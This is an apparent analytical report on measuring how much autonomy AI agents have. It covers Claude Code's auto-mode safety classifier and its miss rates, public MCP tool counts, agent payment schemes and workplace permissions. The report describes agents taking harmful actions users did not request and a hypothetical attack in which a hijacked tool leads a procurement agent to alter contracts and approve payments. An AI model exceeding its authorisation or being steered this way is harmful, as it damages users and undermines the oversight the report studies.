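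Anthropic responded by asking users for approval less often. In auto mode, most prompts are replaced by a classifier, a second AI model that only allows or blocks actions. If it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading a file or editing one inside the project doesn't require the classifier's approval. Auto mode suspends users' broadest standing rules, such as one allowing any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

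On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless a user or administrator had chosen another setting. It remained optional for Enterprise and API customers. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week, and that it would notify Enterprise administrators before changing theirs.

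The experimental results in the release all concern Claude Code and may not apply to other kinds of work. According to the February study, people can test code more easily than they can verify an agent's output in law, medicine or finance.

Other companies are making similar changes. OpenAI's automated reviewer reduced the number of times Codex stopped for a person by a factor of roughly 200 in internal use, according to Trębacz and colleagues. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they could neither inspect nor control very well.

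Auto mode also complicates the measurement of autonomy, because an action that only the classifier checked still counts towards the unsupervised action rate. If a developer switches from confirming every command to relying on auto mode without looking, her rate could rise from 0% to nearly 100%, even if the classifier catches more dangerous commands than she did. A useful indicator would have to separate actions checked by software from those not checked at all.

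### Do people or classifiers catch more?

To test whether the classifier catches more, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer.

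Anthropic reports that 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 dangerous commands and let 110 through. People refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

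Most people in this study approved the commands that were known to be dangerous. The 97% approval rate could not show this, because no one knows which commands in ordinary use are dangerous. But the testers had no code of their own to protect and may have assumed that nothing in a study could do real damage. Developers working on their own company's systems might do better, but probably would not reach 89%.

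An independent experiment found a much smaller difference between human and automated review. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who approved each action individually blocked roughly 60% of those seven, compared with about 54% for an automated reviewer, a difference that could be due to chance. A group that set standing rules in advance blocked only about 40%, mostly because they chose rules that told the agent to ask for approval and then gave it.

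Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They had just practised judging similar actions, they faced at most 18 prompts, and the actions were familiar ones, such as spending money or deleting something. Fatigue can't explain the whole difference, because Anthropic's testers did poorly even early in their sessions. Approval seems to work much better when people understand the question and have recently thought about what could go wrong.

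Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, 2.4% of sessions did.

These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. They are not the rates for ordinary use, and the comparison between them holds only if the system flags manual and auto mode sessions equally often. If it flagged 1,000 of every million manual sessions but 3,000 of every million auto mode sessions, there would be 63 seriously harmful sessions per million under manual approval and 72 under auto mode, which would reverse the result.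 Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Claude Code. In the August release, it promotes auto mode partly by saying that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests. Willison (2026), a software developer, comments on the release in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts that constant prompts wear people down but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

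Anthropic's earlier figures were less favourable. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went further than its user had authorised. In most of the misses that researchers examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic warned then that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in August it still recommended that people review important changes to production infrastructure.

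### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic argues from the February data that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". As part of its evidence, it compares the longest turns, then about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, with an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person nearly five hours.

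These numbers measure different things, as Anthropic acknowledges. METR (2026), the research organisation that produced the five-hour estimate, measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to do it. Turn duration is how long the agent runs. If an agent does five hours' worth of human work in 20 minutes, the turn lasts only 20 minutes, so the comparison suggests a large overhang even though the user delegated the entire task. Baumann and colleagues compare their 55-minute figure with a more recent estimate of 12 hours, and that comparison has the same problem.

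A 50% chance of success is also a low standard for "can handle". Few people would let an agent work unsupervised on a production database at those odds, and holding it back doesn't waste any ability it has. The estimates for very long tasks are uncertain because only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take people eight hours or more.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI data and a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request to Codex. In its sample of individual users, the share who made at least one request a month for more than eight hours of human work had risen from 2.1% to 25.6% by mid-2026. The figure does not show whether Codex succeeded, but it does show that about a quarter of these users were trying to delegate tasks as long as the hardest ones in METR's tests. The length of their turns would not have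 revealed this.

Turn duration also does not show how many agents are running at once. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee using Codex had it running for 2.5 hours in total. At the 99th percentile, the recent average was about 71 hours a day, which requires several agents running at once. Six agents working for 12 hours each would reach that total even if no single turn lasted more than an hour.

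Anthropic's other evidence, which avoids the problem of units, is that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. This suggests that users' habits mattered as well as the models' abilities. But users switch to a new model gradually, and Anthropic plotted seven-day averages, so a sudden jump could have looked gradual. Jellyfish Research separated the models and found that the longest runs with Claude Opus 4.7 spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90, within the previous model's range. This is better evidence for Anthropic's explanation than the smooth growth.

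Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But these employees know the product unusually well, and the models also improved during those months.

The change of default in August is stronger evidence that permission, as well as ability, had been limiting what agents did. Anthropic let them act without asking by changing a setting, and didn't need a more capable model to do it. Whether agents can safely work this way depends on how often they cause serious harm when nobody is checking, and neither release includes that rate for ordinary sessions.

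## Counting the tools built for agents

Nobody has records like Anthropic's for agents in general, but many of the tools that agents use are public. Developers publish programs that connect agents to calendars, databases, web browsers and payment services, along with descriptions of what each program can do. Anyone can collect these descriptions to learn what agents could do with these tools.

The dominant standard for such tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that offers tools to any agent that follows the standard. A calendar server, for example, might offer one tool to list appointments and another to create them. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a study of 177,436 MCP tools, which it summarises in the blog post *How are AI Agents used?* The study's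 best-known finding is that action tools, which change something outside the agent, grew from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months.

### From 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers

The institute's researchers searched GitHub for projects described as MCP servers that had at least one star, a kind of public bookmark. They added servers from an online registry called Smithery and checked the result against two lists of prominent servers. After removing duplicates and projects without stars from the 73,338 candidates, they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to discard entries that were documentation or unrelated code. They kept only servers whose descriptions clearly defined their tools. This left 19,388 servers with about nine tools each.

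The researchers dated each tool by the creation of its server, but read the tool descriptions later, on 1 October 2025 for older servers and 1 February 2026 for newer ones. If a developer created a server in January 2025 and added a payment tool in August, the tool counts from January. This makes the early totals too high and growth look too slow. The early totals also omit servers that their owners deleted before the researchers looked, which has the opposite effect.

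### Perception, reasoning and action

Claude then sorted the tools into three classes, following a scheme from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation:

- Perception tools gather information, for example by searching the web or querying a database.
- Reasoning tools process information, for example by calculating or planning.
- Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or making a trade.

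These classes resemble read and write permissions. They do not account for the size of a tool's effect or whether it can be reversed, so a tool that adds a calendar entry and one that sends cryptocurrency both count as action tools.

To check Claude's classifications, 14 people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools or servers without seeing its answers. They agreed with Claude 81% of the time on perception, reasoning and action, and 78% of the time on the kind of work a server was for. Some of this agreement could be due to chance, especially if most servers are for the same kind of work. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.7 for the three classes but only 0.32 for the kind of work, so the figures on action tools are more reliable than those on what agents are for.

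To estimate how much was at stake, the researchers also matched each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and then to the occupations whose workers perform that task. Each occupation has a score from 0 to 100, based on workers' answers about how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and finances. Most action tools belonged to occupations with medium stakes, such as computer systems administration.

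Developers have published many action tools for financial work. The researchers call finance an exception because its high-stakes occupations have more of these tools than the overall pattern would predict. However, the curve describing that pattern explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so being above it means little.

An occupation's score is also a crude guide to a single tool. The medical tools in the collection could process images but not authorise prescriptions, yet they get the score for the whole occupation. A file editor gets the same score whether it edits a test file or the settings of a live database. Anthropic's risk scores for single tool calls avoid this problem, but only Anthropic can produce them.

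### What people downloaded

A published tool may have no users, so the researchers used monthly downloads from NPM and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python software, as a proxy for use. They could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures. Downloads of these servers rose from about 80,000 to 14 million a month in roughly a year, while the full collection grew from 4,888 to 177,000 published tools.

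The tools that people download differ from those that developers publish:

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads, November 2024 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose (can belong to any class) | 14.3% | 45.4% |

The rise in the action share was steeper for official servers, those published by registered companies such as PayPal and Google, where it went from 21% to 71%. (AISI's blog post gives the overall starting point as 24%, against 27% in the full paper.)

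General-purpose tools account for much of the change. They let an agent work in an open environment, such as the web or a whole computer, whereas a narrow tool connects to one service. Their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that can act. Early growth in action tools came mainly from connections to particular software packages. Later, browser and computer control tools gained the most, including Microsoft's Playwright server, which lets an agent operate a web browser. General-purpose servers remained about a fifth of published servers, so the shift came from what people installed rather than what developers wrote.

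Software and IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service came second, with 18% of tools but only 5% of downloads.

The first of these figures depends heavily on the sample and the categories. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) covers 1.33 million tools, extracted from the source code of servers from 17 marketplaces, several of them Chinese. Tang, Chen and Xiao classed only 15% of the tools as software development. Part of the gap comes from labelling, because they counted infrastructure, data, web and AI tools separately, while the institute used one broad category for designing and maintaining IT systems. Adding infrastructure brings their figure to 26%. They also included projects with no stars, which the institute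 left out.

Tang and colleagues also show why counting tools overstates the growth in what agents can do. They sorted 953,172 tools by function and found 58,915 distinct capabilities. For example, 18 of the tools send email through Gmail. Agents had 36 times as many public tools in February 2026 as in January 2025, but many of the new tools must have duplicated existing ones.

### Tools that can pay

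The researchers graded each server's involvement in payments from 0 to 4. At level 1, an agent can only view information, such as an invoice. At level 2, it can create a payment link for someone else to use. At level 3, it can pay through a company such as Stripe or PayPal, and at level 4 it can pay directly, usually in cryptocurrency. One level 4 server, for the Base blockchain, uses its owner's private key and can send money without outside approval.

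The number of servers with payment capabilities rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, or about 8% of the collection. AISI's blog post, whose data ends a month earlier, gives just over 1,200. The researchers describe these servers in the paper's text as able to execute payments, but they label the chart as showing servers with any payment tools, which could include some that only display invoices. Under either definition, each server counts once no matter how much it is used, so the total does not show how many payments agents made or how much money they moved.

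### Tools written with AI help

Agents also help write the tools that other agents use. The researchers looked for signs of this in each project's first month, such as a coding agent credited as co-author, a settings file for a coding agent, or changes made from a known agent's account. The share of new servers with such signs rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

This method probably understates how common AI help is, because it misses code that developers copied from a chatbot. Of 197 projects checked, a commercial detector classified 85 as having AI-written descriptions, and the researchers' method had flagged only 24 of those. But the rise may partly reflect a change in labelling, since some coding agents now automatically add themselves as co-authors.

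AISI concludes that human developers are no longer the bottleneck in making tools. This is plausible for writing code, but the figures do not show that agents are extending their own authority. People may have asked for most of these servers, and someone still has to install a server and supply its credentials.

### A download is not a call

A download records that a person or an automated process installed a server, which an agent might then use a thousand times or never. A company that starts every coding job on a fresh virtual machine may download the same server hundreds of times a day, while one that keeps a saved copy downloads it once. The figures also leave out servers that run remotely and ready-made connections in products such as the Claude app. The researchers warn that downloads may mostly show what developers are trying out.

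Two features of the calculation make the 65% figure less reliable. First, 13 servers accounted for 79% of downloads on NPM, so misclassifying one of them could change the figure noticeably. Second, the researchers had download counts only for whole servers and treated each download as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose people download two servers 1,000 times each. One controls a browser and has 20 tools, 15 of them action tools, while the other looks up documents and has two perception tools. Action tools then make up 68% of the counted tool uses, although half the downloads were of a server with no action tools.

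The count includes no private tools. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, reports that companies use internal MCP servers more than public ones. Internal servers are also probably where companies keep the tools that change their own customer records or accounts. The number of public tools for high-stakes work is therefore a minimum for the total, as the institute's researchers acknowledge.

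The count also misses tools that come built into an agent. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding agents' work on GitHub, contains 28.5 million tool calls, nearly all by GitHub's own agent. File operations made up 39.9% of the calls and shell commands 37.4%. The coding agent in the earlier example could delete a database through its shell even if no one had downloaded an MCP server.

### Why 65% and 93% can both be right

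Counting calls gives a very different impression from counting tools. Composio connects agents to other companies' apps, so agents' requests pass through its systems. In its *Agents @ Work* (2026), updated on 18 November, 93% of a week's actions only read data. Another 2.6% created something, 2.6% updated something and 2.0% deleted something.

The growth in action tools is compatible with most calls being reads. An email server might have three tools, which read, send and delete messages. The institute's method counts one installation as a download of all three, so action tools make up 67% of the server's downloads. If the agent reads 13 messages for every one it sends or deletes, 93% of its calls are reads. The share of downloads describes what the agent is equipped to do, while the share of calls describes how often it does each thing. An agent usually has to read several things before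 it changes one, so a high share of reads is normal even for an agent with wide powers.

The two sources also cover different agents. The download figures come mostly from developers and mostly reflect software tools, while communication apps account for over 40% of Composio's traffic and developer tools for less than 5%. This mix affects the 93% figure because the ratio of reads to writes varies widely between jobs. Agents made 108 reads for every write in calendars and 44 in email, but only 7 in commerce and finance and 1.8 in customer support. If customers shifted from scheduling to support, the share of writes would rise sharply even if no agent gained a new permission.

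The 2.0% of actions that are deletions could also be a large number. Composio does not publish its total number of actions, but it reports more than 30 million events in a week that could start an agent's work, such as an incoming email. If each event led to one action, 2.0% would be 600,000 deletions a week. The percentage also doesn't show whether agents are deleting spam or customer records.

Composio sells access to more than 20,000 tools across more than 1,000 apps, and figures showing that agents are busy but seldom change anything help it sell to cautious companies. The company calls its figures an indicative snapshot, draws them from a sample of its own traffic, and publishes many of them only as ranges. Outsiders cannot check these figures, but with enough time they could repeat most of the institute's count.

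Neither source shows whether a person approved the action. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that use MCP servers. Of these, 90.8% kept logs, but only 37.2% had a step that stopped a tool from running until someone approved it. In most of the others, the model could call any tool that was switched on.

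### What a regulator could do with the count

The study is part of a collaboration between the institute and the Bank of England, which is responsible for the UK's financial stability. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that financial firms used advanced AI for core decisions such as lending or trading. But the committee expected the risks to grow, possibly fast, and asked the Bank and the FCA to work further on agents in payments and financial markets. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter from the Bank's deputy governor to a parliamentary committee, lists work with the institute on frontier AI agents among the ways the Bank is studying these risks.

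Tool counts are useful mainly because they can show new developments before surveys do. A server that let agents use a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025 and became official in April. Coinbase announced an agent wallet on its website in mid-2025, but surveys of financial firms did not yet show such wallets when the institute's researchers compared the methods. The Bank of England and the FCA run their survey only every two years, most recently for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026).

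A regulator could rerun the count every month and watch for jumps at level 4, where there may be no payment company to stop or reverse a transfer. It could then ask the firms involved how much money their agents can move and who has to approve it. Surveys and interviews are slower, but they can cover private tools, and a regulator can require the firms it regulates to answer. The payment scale also fits the concerns of the FCA, which set out its expectations for firms in November 2026 in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the FCA worries most about agents that go beyond giving information and start transactions, move money or arrange borrowing, which is roughly the step from level 1 to levels 3 and 4 on the institute's scale.

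The growth of general-purpose tools makes this kind of monitoring less informative. An agent with a browser and a saved card can buy something from almost any online shop, but the institute's method would record a browser tool and no payment tool. The count would also miss tools that agents write for themselves as needed and never publish. The researchers suggest also tracking published "skills" (written instructions for using general-purpose tools on a particular task) and measuring what share of transactions agents carry out.

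That last measure requires knowing which transactions agents made. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA is planning a framework to cover agents' identity and delegated authority. If agents' payments had to carry the agent's identity, regulators could count them, including those made through an ordinary browser, much as futures exchanges count automated orders.

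## Payment credentials: what agents are allowed to spend

A payment tool of the kind AISI counted cannot move money until someone supplies a payment credential, meaning anything a bank, card network or blockchain accepts as permission to pay. The credential determines how much an agent could spend, which can be far more than the spending recorded in its receipts. Companies rarely publish this limit.

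### How an agent gets money to spend

An agent can hold spending power in four main ways, which some schemes combine:

- Connected account: the user gives the agent a login or a saved card, and the agent buys as if it were the user.
- Limited token: a card network or payment company issues a substitute card number that works only for the agent, for one purchase, or both.
- Signed mandate: the user digitally signs a statement of what the agent may buy, and other companies' software checks each purchase against it.
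- Cryptocurrency wallet: the agent can use the private key that controls the wallet, and so can send whatever the wallet holds.

Connected accounts are the simplest of these and the hardest to count. Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, can make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They can also sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). If an online shop keeps the user's card on file, that login may be enough to buy something, even though nobody issued it as a payment credential. The shop might not know that an agent made the purchase.

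Payment tokens give agents narrower access. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets Dots pay by card without seeing the card's details. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), the user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items and the total and approves them with a check such as a fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date.

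An agent with this wallet can shop but has no authority to spend, because a person has to act before any money moves. OpenAI expects that users will eventually set limits on amounts, categories or time periods and leave the purchases to the agent.

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe had already built a similar token into their Agentic Commerce Protocol. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the token works once, for one merchant and one checkout, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. Fortune (2025) reported that users had to agree explicitly to each step when the protocol launched. OpenAI soon moved away from Instant Checkout, the shopping feature that used the protocol, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

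The Visa Intelligent Commerce programme issues tokens specific to an agent. The user can preset dollar limits and types of shop, or ask to approve purchases as they happen, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. Visa lets the agent enter the token in a shop's ordinary guest checkout, so the shop may be unable to tell the sale from any other card sale. Visa still knows that it issued the token to an agent.

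### Buying while the user is away

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed mandates. The payment company Worldline gives the example of a consumer who wants a new pair of sneakers the moment they go on sale, provided they cost less than €250. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent drafts a mandate that contains these conditions and identifies the digital key the agent will sign with.
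2. The user approves the mandate on a trusted screen, which has to run on ordinary code, without a language model.
3. When the sneakers go on sale, the agent obtains a signed checkout from the shop and signs a second mandate for that exact purchase.
4. The company that holds the user's card details checks the purchase against the user's conditions and releases a payment credential.
5. The shop makes its own check and completes the sale.

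The protocol also has a mode in which users who are present approve the final basket themselves. For absent users, it recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows. An agent may try another purchase under the same permission only if the previous one was rejected, so it can't use one permission to buy several pairs of sneakers.

Mastercard developed a comparable record, Verifiable Intent, with Google and announced it in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026). The record stores the consumer's consent, the limits they set and what the agent did. Mastercard plans to add it to Agent Pay, its programme for agents' card purchases. PPC Land reports that Verifiable Intent covers both supervised and fully autonomous buying.

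Another scheme, x402, serves mainly programs that buy data or computing from other programs. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a payment works. An agent asks a server for something, and the server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar. A company called a facilitator then submits the payment to a blockchain and covers the transaction fee. No person has to take part. Unless the wallet's software sets a lower limit, the agent can keep paying until the wallet is empty.

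| Scheme | Who sets the limit | Must a person be present? | Can a payment be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | The user, for each purchase | Yes | Yes, if the card's dispute rules cover it |
| OpenAI and Stripe's protocol | The user, by approving the checkout total | Yes | Yes, through the merchant's refunds and chargebacks |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | The user, in advance or for each purchase | Only if the user asks for approval prompts | Yes, if the card's dispute rules cover it |
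| Mastercard Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | The user | No | Yes, if the card's dispute rules cover it |
| AP2 | The user, in the mandate | No, if the user has signed conditions in advance | Depends on the payment method |
| x402 | Whoever funds the wallet or sets its rules | No | Only if the seller sends the money back |

Card rules are clearest for familiar problems, such as a defective item. In a study with the data company Artemis, Visa acknowledges that it isn't obvious whether the user, the agent's operator, the model's developer or the merchant should pay if an agent buys the wrong thing or a malicious instruction redirects its spending. AP2's mandates can serve as evidence of what the user authorised, but the specification leaves dispute handling to others.

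### Many partners, few payments

The card companies' largest figures measure preparation for agent payments. More than 60 firms supported AP2 at its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Visa had more than 100 partners by late 2025, but PYMNTS's *Visa Prepares Merchants for AI at the Checkout* reports only "hundreds" of completed agent transactions, all under controlled conditions.

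By October 2026, nearly 50 AI partners were using Visa's system in production, and Visa expected that number to double within months (PYMNTS, *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce*, 2026). The 5.2 billion in the article's title is the total number of Visa payment credentials, most of which have nothing to do with agents. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that agent transactions were still few, but that business purchases showed more promise.

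In The Paypers' *MPE 2026 Strategic talks*, Mastercard said 99% of card issuers could support agent tokens. At the time, the first transactions had only recently taken place and pilots were still running. The figure doesn't show how many issuers had issued tokens or whether those tokens had been used for payments.

The gap between credentials and use also appears in public blockchain records. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found 20,922 registered agent identities that offered services through MCP, but only 605 wallets linked to them, of which 445 were active. Several identities can share a wallet, so more than 445 agents may have been active. Even so, the number of registered identities is a poor measure of how many agents are paying for things.

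### How much x402 activity is real?

Outsiders can count every x402 payment because the blockchain records it. Between September 2025 and June 2026, Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million payments on the Base blockchain, worth $44.1 million. Most of the payments never left the payer's own group of wallets, so these totals are weak evidence of a busy economy of agents.

The study traced where wallets got their money and where the recipients sent it. It classed a payment as fictitious if a wallet paid itself or if the money only circulated inside a closed group, and as internal if the payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group but some money left that group.

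| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| To someone outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets produced most of the fictitious payments by paying themselves 27 million times in November 2025. Internal payments are harder to judge, because a company that holds wallets for its customers might move money between them in return for real services that the blockchain would not show. But in one large group, for a total cost of $6,917, an operator funded 337 wallets that made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which returned 98% of the money to the operator.

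Such payments are cheap because the facilitator covers the fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $355,000. Public lists rank services by number of transactions, which gives operators a reason to inflate their counts. When the largest facilitator began charging on 1 January 2026, the number of daily payments fell sharply, though some operators were shutting down their wallets around the same time.

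The researchers could only narrow genuine spending to between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure includes only payments from payers outside any identified group to services listed in x402's main catalogue. The upper figure includes every payment they could not prove fictitious. Even the lower figure may include payments by people or simple scripts, because the blockchain doesn't record whether an AI agent made the payment.

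Artemis also filters out suspicious payments, using rules it keeps partly secret so that operators can't evade them. According to Four Pillars, the filter marked an average of 64% of x402 transactions as artificial over the three months to early February 2026. In the study that Visa commissioned, Artemis counted 109.6 million transactions worth $15.0 million between May 2025 and April 2026, after these exclusions. That is an average of about 14 cents, although Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent.

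Ling and colleagues found only 20.5 million payments on Base that went outside an identified group, but these were worth $12.8 million, not far below Artemis's total. By either estimate, x402 has moved very little money. The two studies cover different periods and blockchains, so their totals may be close partly by chance, but the similarity suggests that the way an analyst filters the data affects dollar totals less than it affects payment counts.

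### Ten million Muse accounts

Consumer agents may already spend far more than the $15.0 million that Artemis counted on x402. Meta reports an average purchase of roughly $200 for Muse, its personal agent, and only 75,000 purchases of that size would match the x402 total.

CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports from Meta's call with investors that a quarter of them use it daily, most commonly for shopping, and that the average purchase is over $200. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse helps complete, so it has an interest in presenting Muse as widely used for shopping.

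The 10 million accounts may include some users who have connected a bank account and others who have connected only a calendar, so the figure doesn't show how many users let Muse spend money. Meta's figures also leave out the number of purchases, so total spending can't be calculated from the average. Muse would spend $2 million a month if one account in a thousand made a single $200 purchase each month, and $200 million if one in ten did.

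The only sign on the call of how much Muse could spend was that Meta had to ask Stripe to raise its credit limits in the first week because purchases exceeded expectations. Zuckerberg did not say what the limits were or how far they rose.

Dots present the same problem. In December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month and gave those in the US access to ChatGPT Wallet. The number of subscribers measures how many people could add a card, but not how many have.

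### Spending power that sales data miss

Agents can be authorized to spend far more than they actually spend. Suppose a million people each let an agent spend up to $500 a month without asking. Together the agents have authority to spend $500 million a month. If they spend an average of $20 each a month, they use $20 million of it, or 4%.

Sales data record only the $20 million spent, not the $500 cap set in each wallet or the unused $480. If every user raised the cap to $1,000, the agents' authority would double to $1 billion, but sales would stay at $20 million. If every user instead chose to approve each purchase, the agents' authority to spend on their own would fall to zero, and sales could still be $20 million.

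Even that $20 million would not increase total sales if the agents bought only groceries that their users would have bought anyway.

The $500 million is an upper limit, because a bank would decline a purchase if the user's card had too little credit left, and some sellers refuse agents altogether. Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform, and United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block them from booking tickets, as Constantin reports.

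The companies that run the wallets could calculate the total agents are allowed to spend, because they store the spending caps. Merchants usually could not. Under AP2, for example, an agent has to show a merchant only the conditions needed to check that purchase. A regulator could ask wallet companies for three figures: how many agents can pay, how much they could spend this month without approval, and how much they did spend. US banks already give their regulators a similar figure, the unused credit on their customers' cards.

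## Workplace accounts and unsanctioned use by employees

Most office tasks require access to email, documents and company records rather than a wallet. Agents get this access through the accounts and permissions that companies already manage for their staff, and sometimes through tools that employees connect without approval. Companies record who can sign in to which systems, but these records show much less about what an agent can do after signing in.

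### Borrowed accounts, service accounts and personal tools

A connector links an assistant to a workplace system such as a calendar or a file store. The employee signs in and agrees to a list of permissions, and the assistant receives a token that lets it use the system on her behalf. Within those permissions, it can usually reach whatever she can. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes one company whose agent's access controls mirrored its user's permissions.

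A company can instead give an agent a service account, an identity for a program rather than a person. Administrators can list these accounts and their rights, but the agent may have rights that its users lack. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with cyber agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives a hypothetical example in which a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

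Employees also bring their own tools, such as a personal assistant linked to a work calendar or a coding agent run on a company laptop. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that an agent on a laptop acts with its user's privileges and can install software, start MCP servers and schedule scripts without the IT department's approval. A scheduled script can keep running after the employee closes the agent.

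AI assistants that use employees' accounts tend to have broad permissions because companies assign permissions by role. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies settled for this because nobody could adjust a person's permissions for every task. Software could do so for an agent, whose tasks arrive as text, but an assistant using an employee's account starts with all the permissions of that employee's role.

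### One approved application

Suppose a finance manager uses an approved assistant to summarise supplier invoices. She connects it to her email, the company's file store and its accounting system, and agrees to read and write access in all three. The task only requires reading one folder, but her account can also open payroll files and approve payments of up to $50,000, so the assistant can too.

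When a manager connects an AI assistant to her work account, the company's list of connected applications has one entry for it, marked as approved. If a junior clerk connects the same assistant, the list still has one entry, now with two users, although the clerk's assistant can open little more than a folder of receipts. If the manager later gains access to files about a planned merger, her assistant does too, and the list does not change.

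The company could work out what the assistant can reach by combining its list of permissions with the manager's rights in each system. The company would also need the assistant's settings to find out whether the manager has to confirm a payment.

### What logs, networks and scans can see

Identity and permission logs are the best source on approved agents because they show which accounts exist and what rights each account has. They do not cover tools that employees use through personal accounts. AI providers' records have the same gap when they cover only business products. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) combines job titles with records from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's centrally administered workplace product, but that data does not include employees' use of personal ChatGPT accounts at work.

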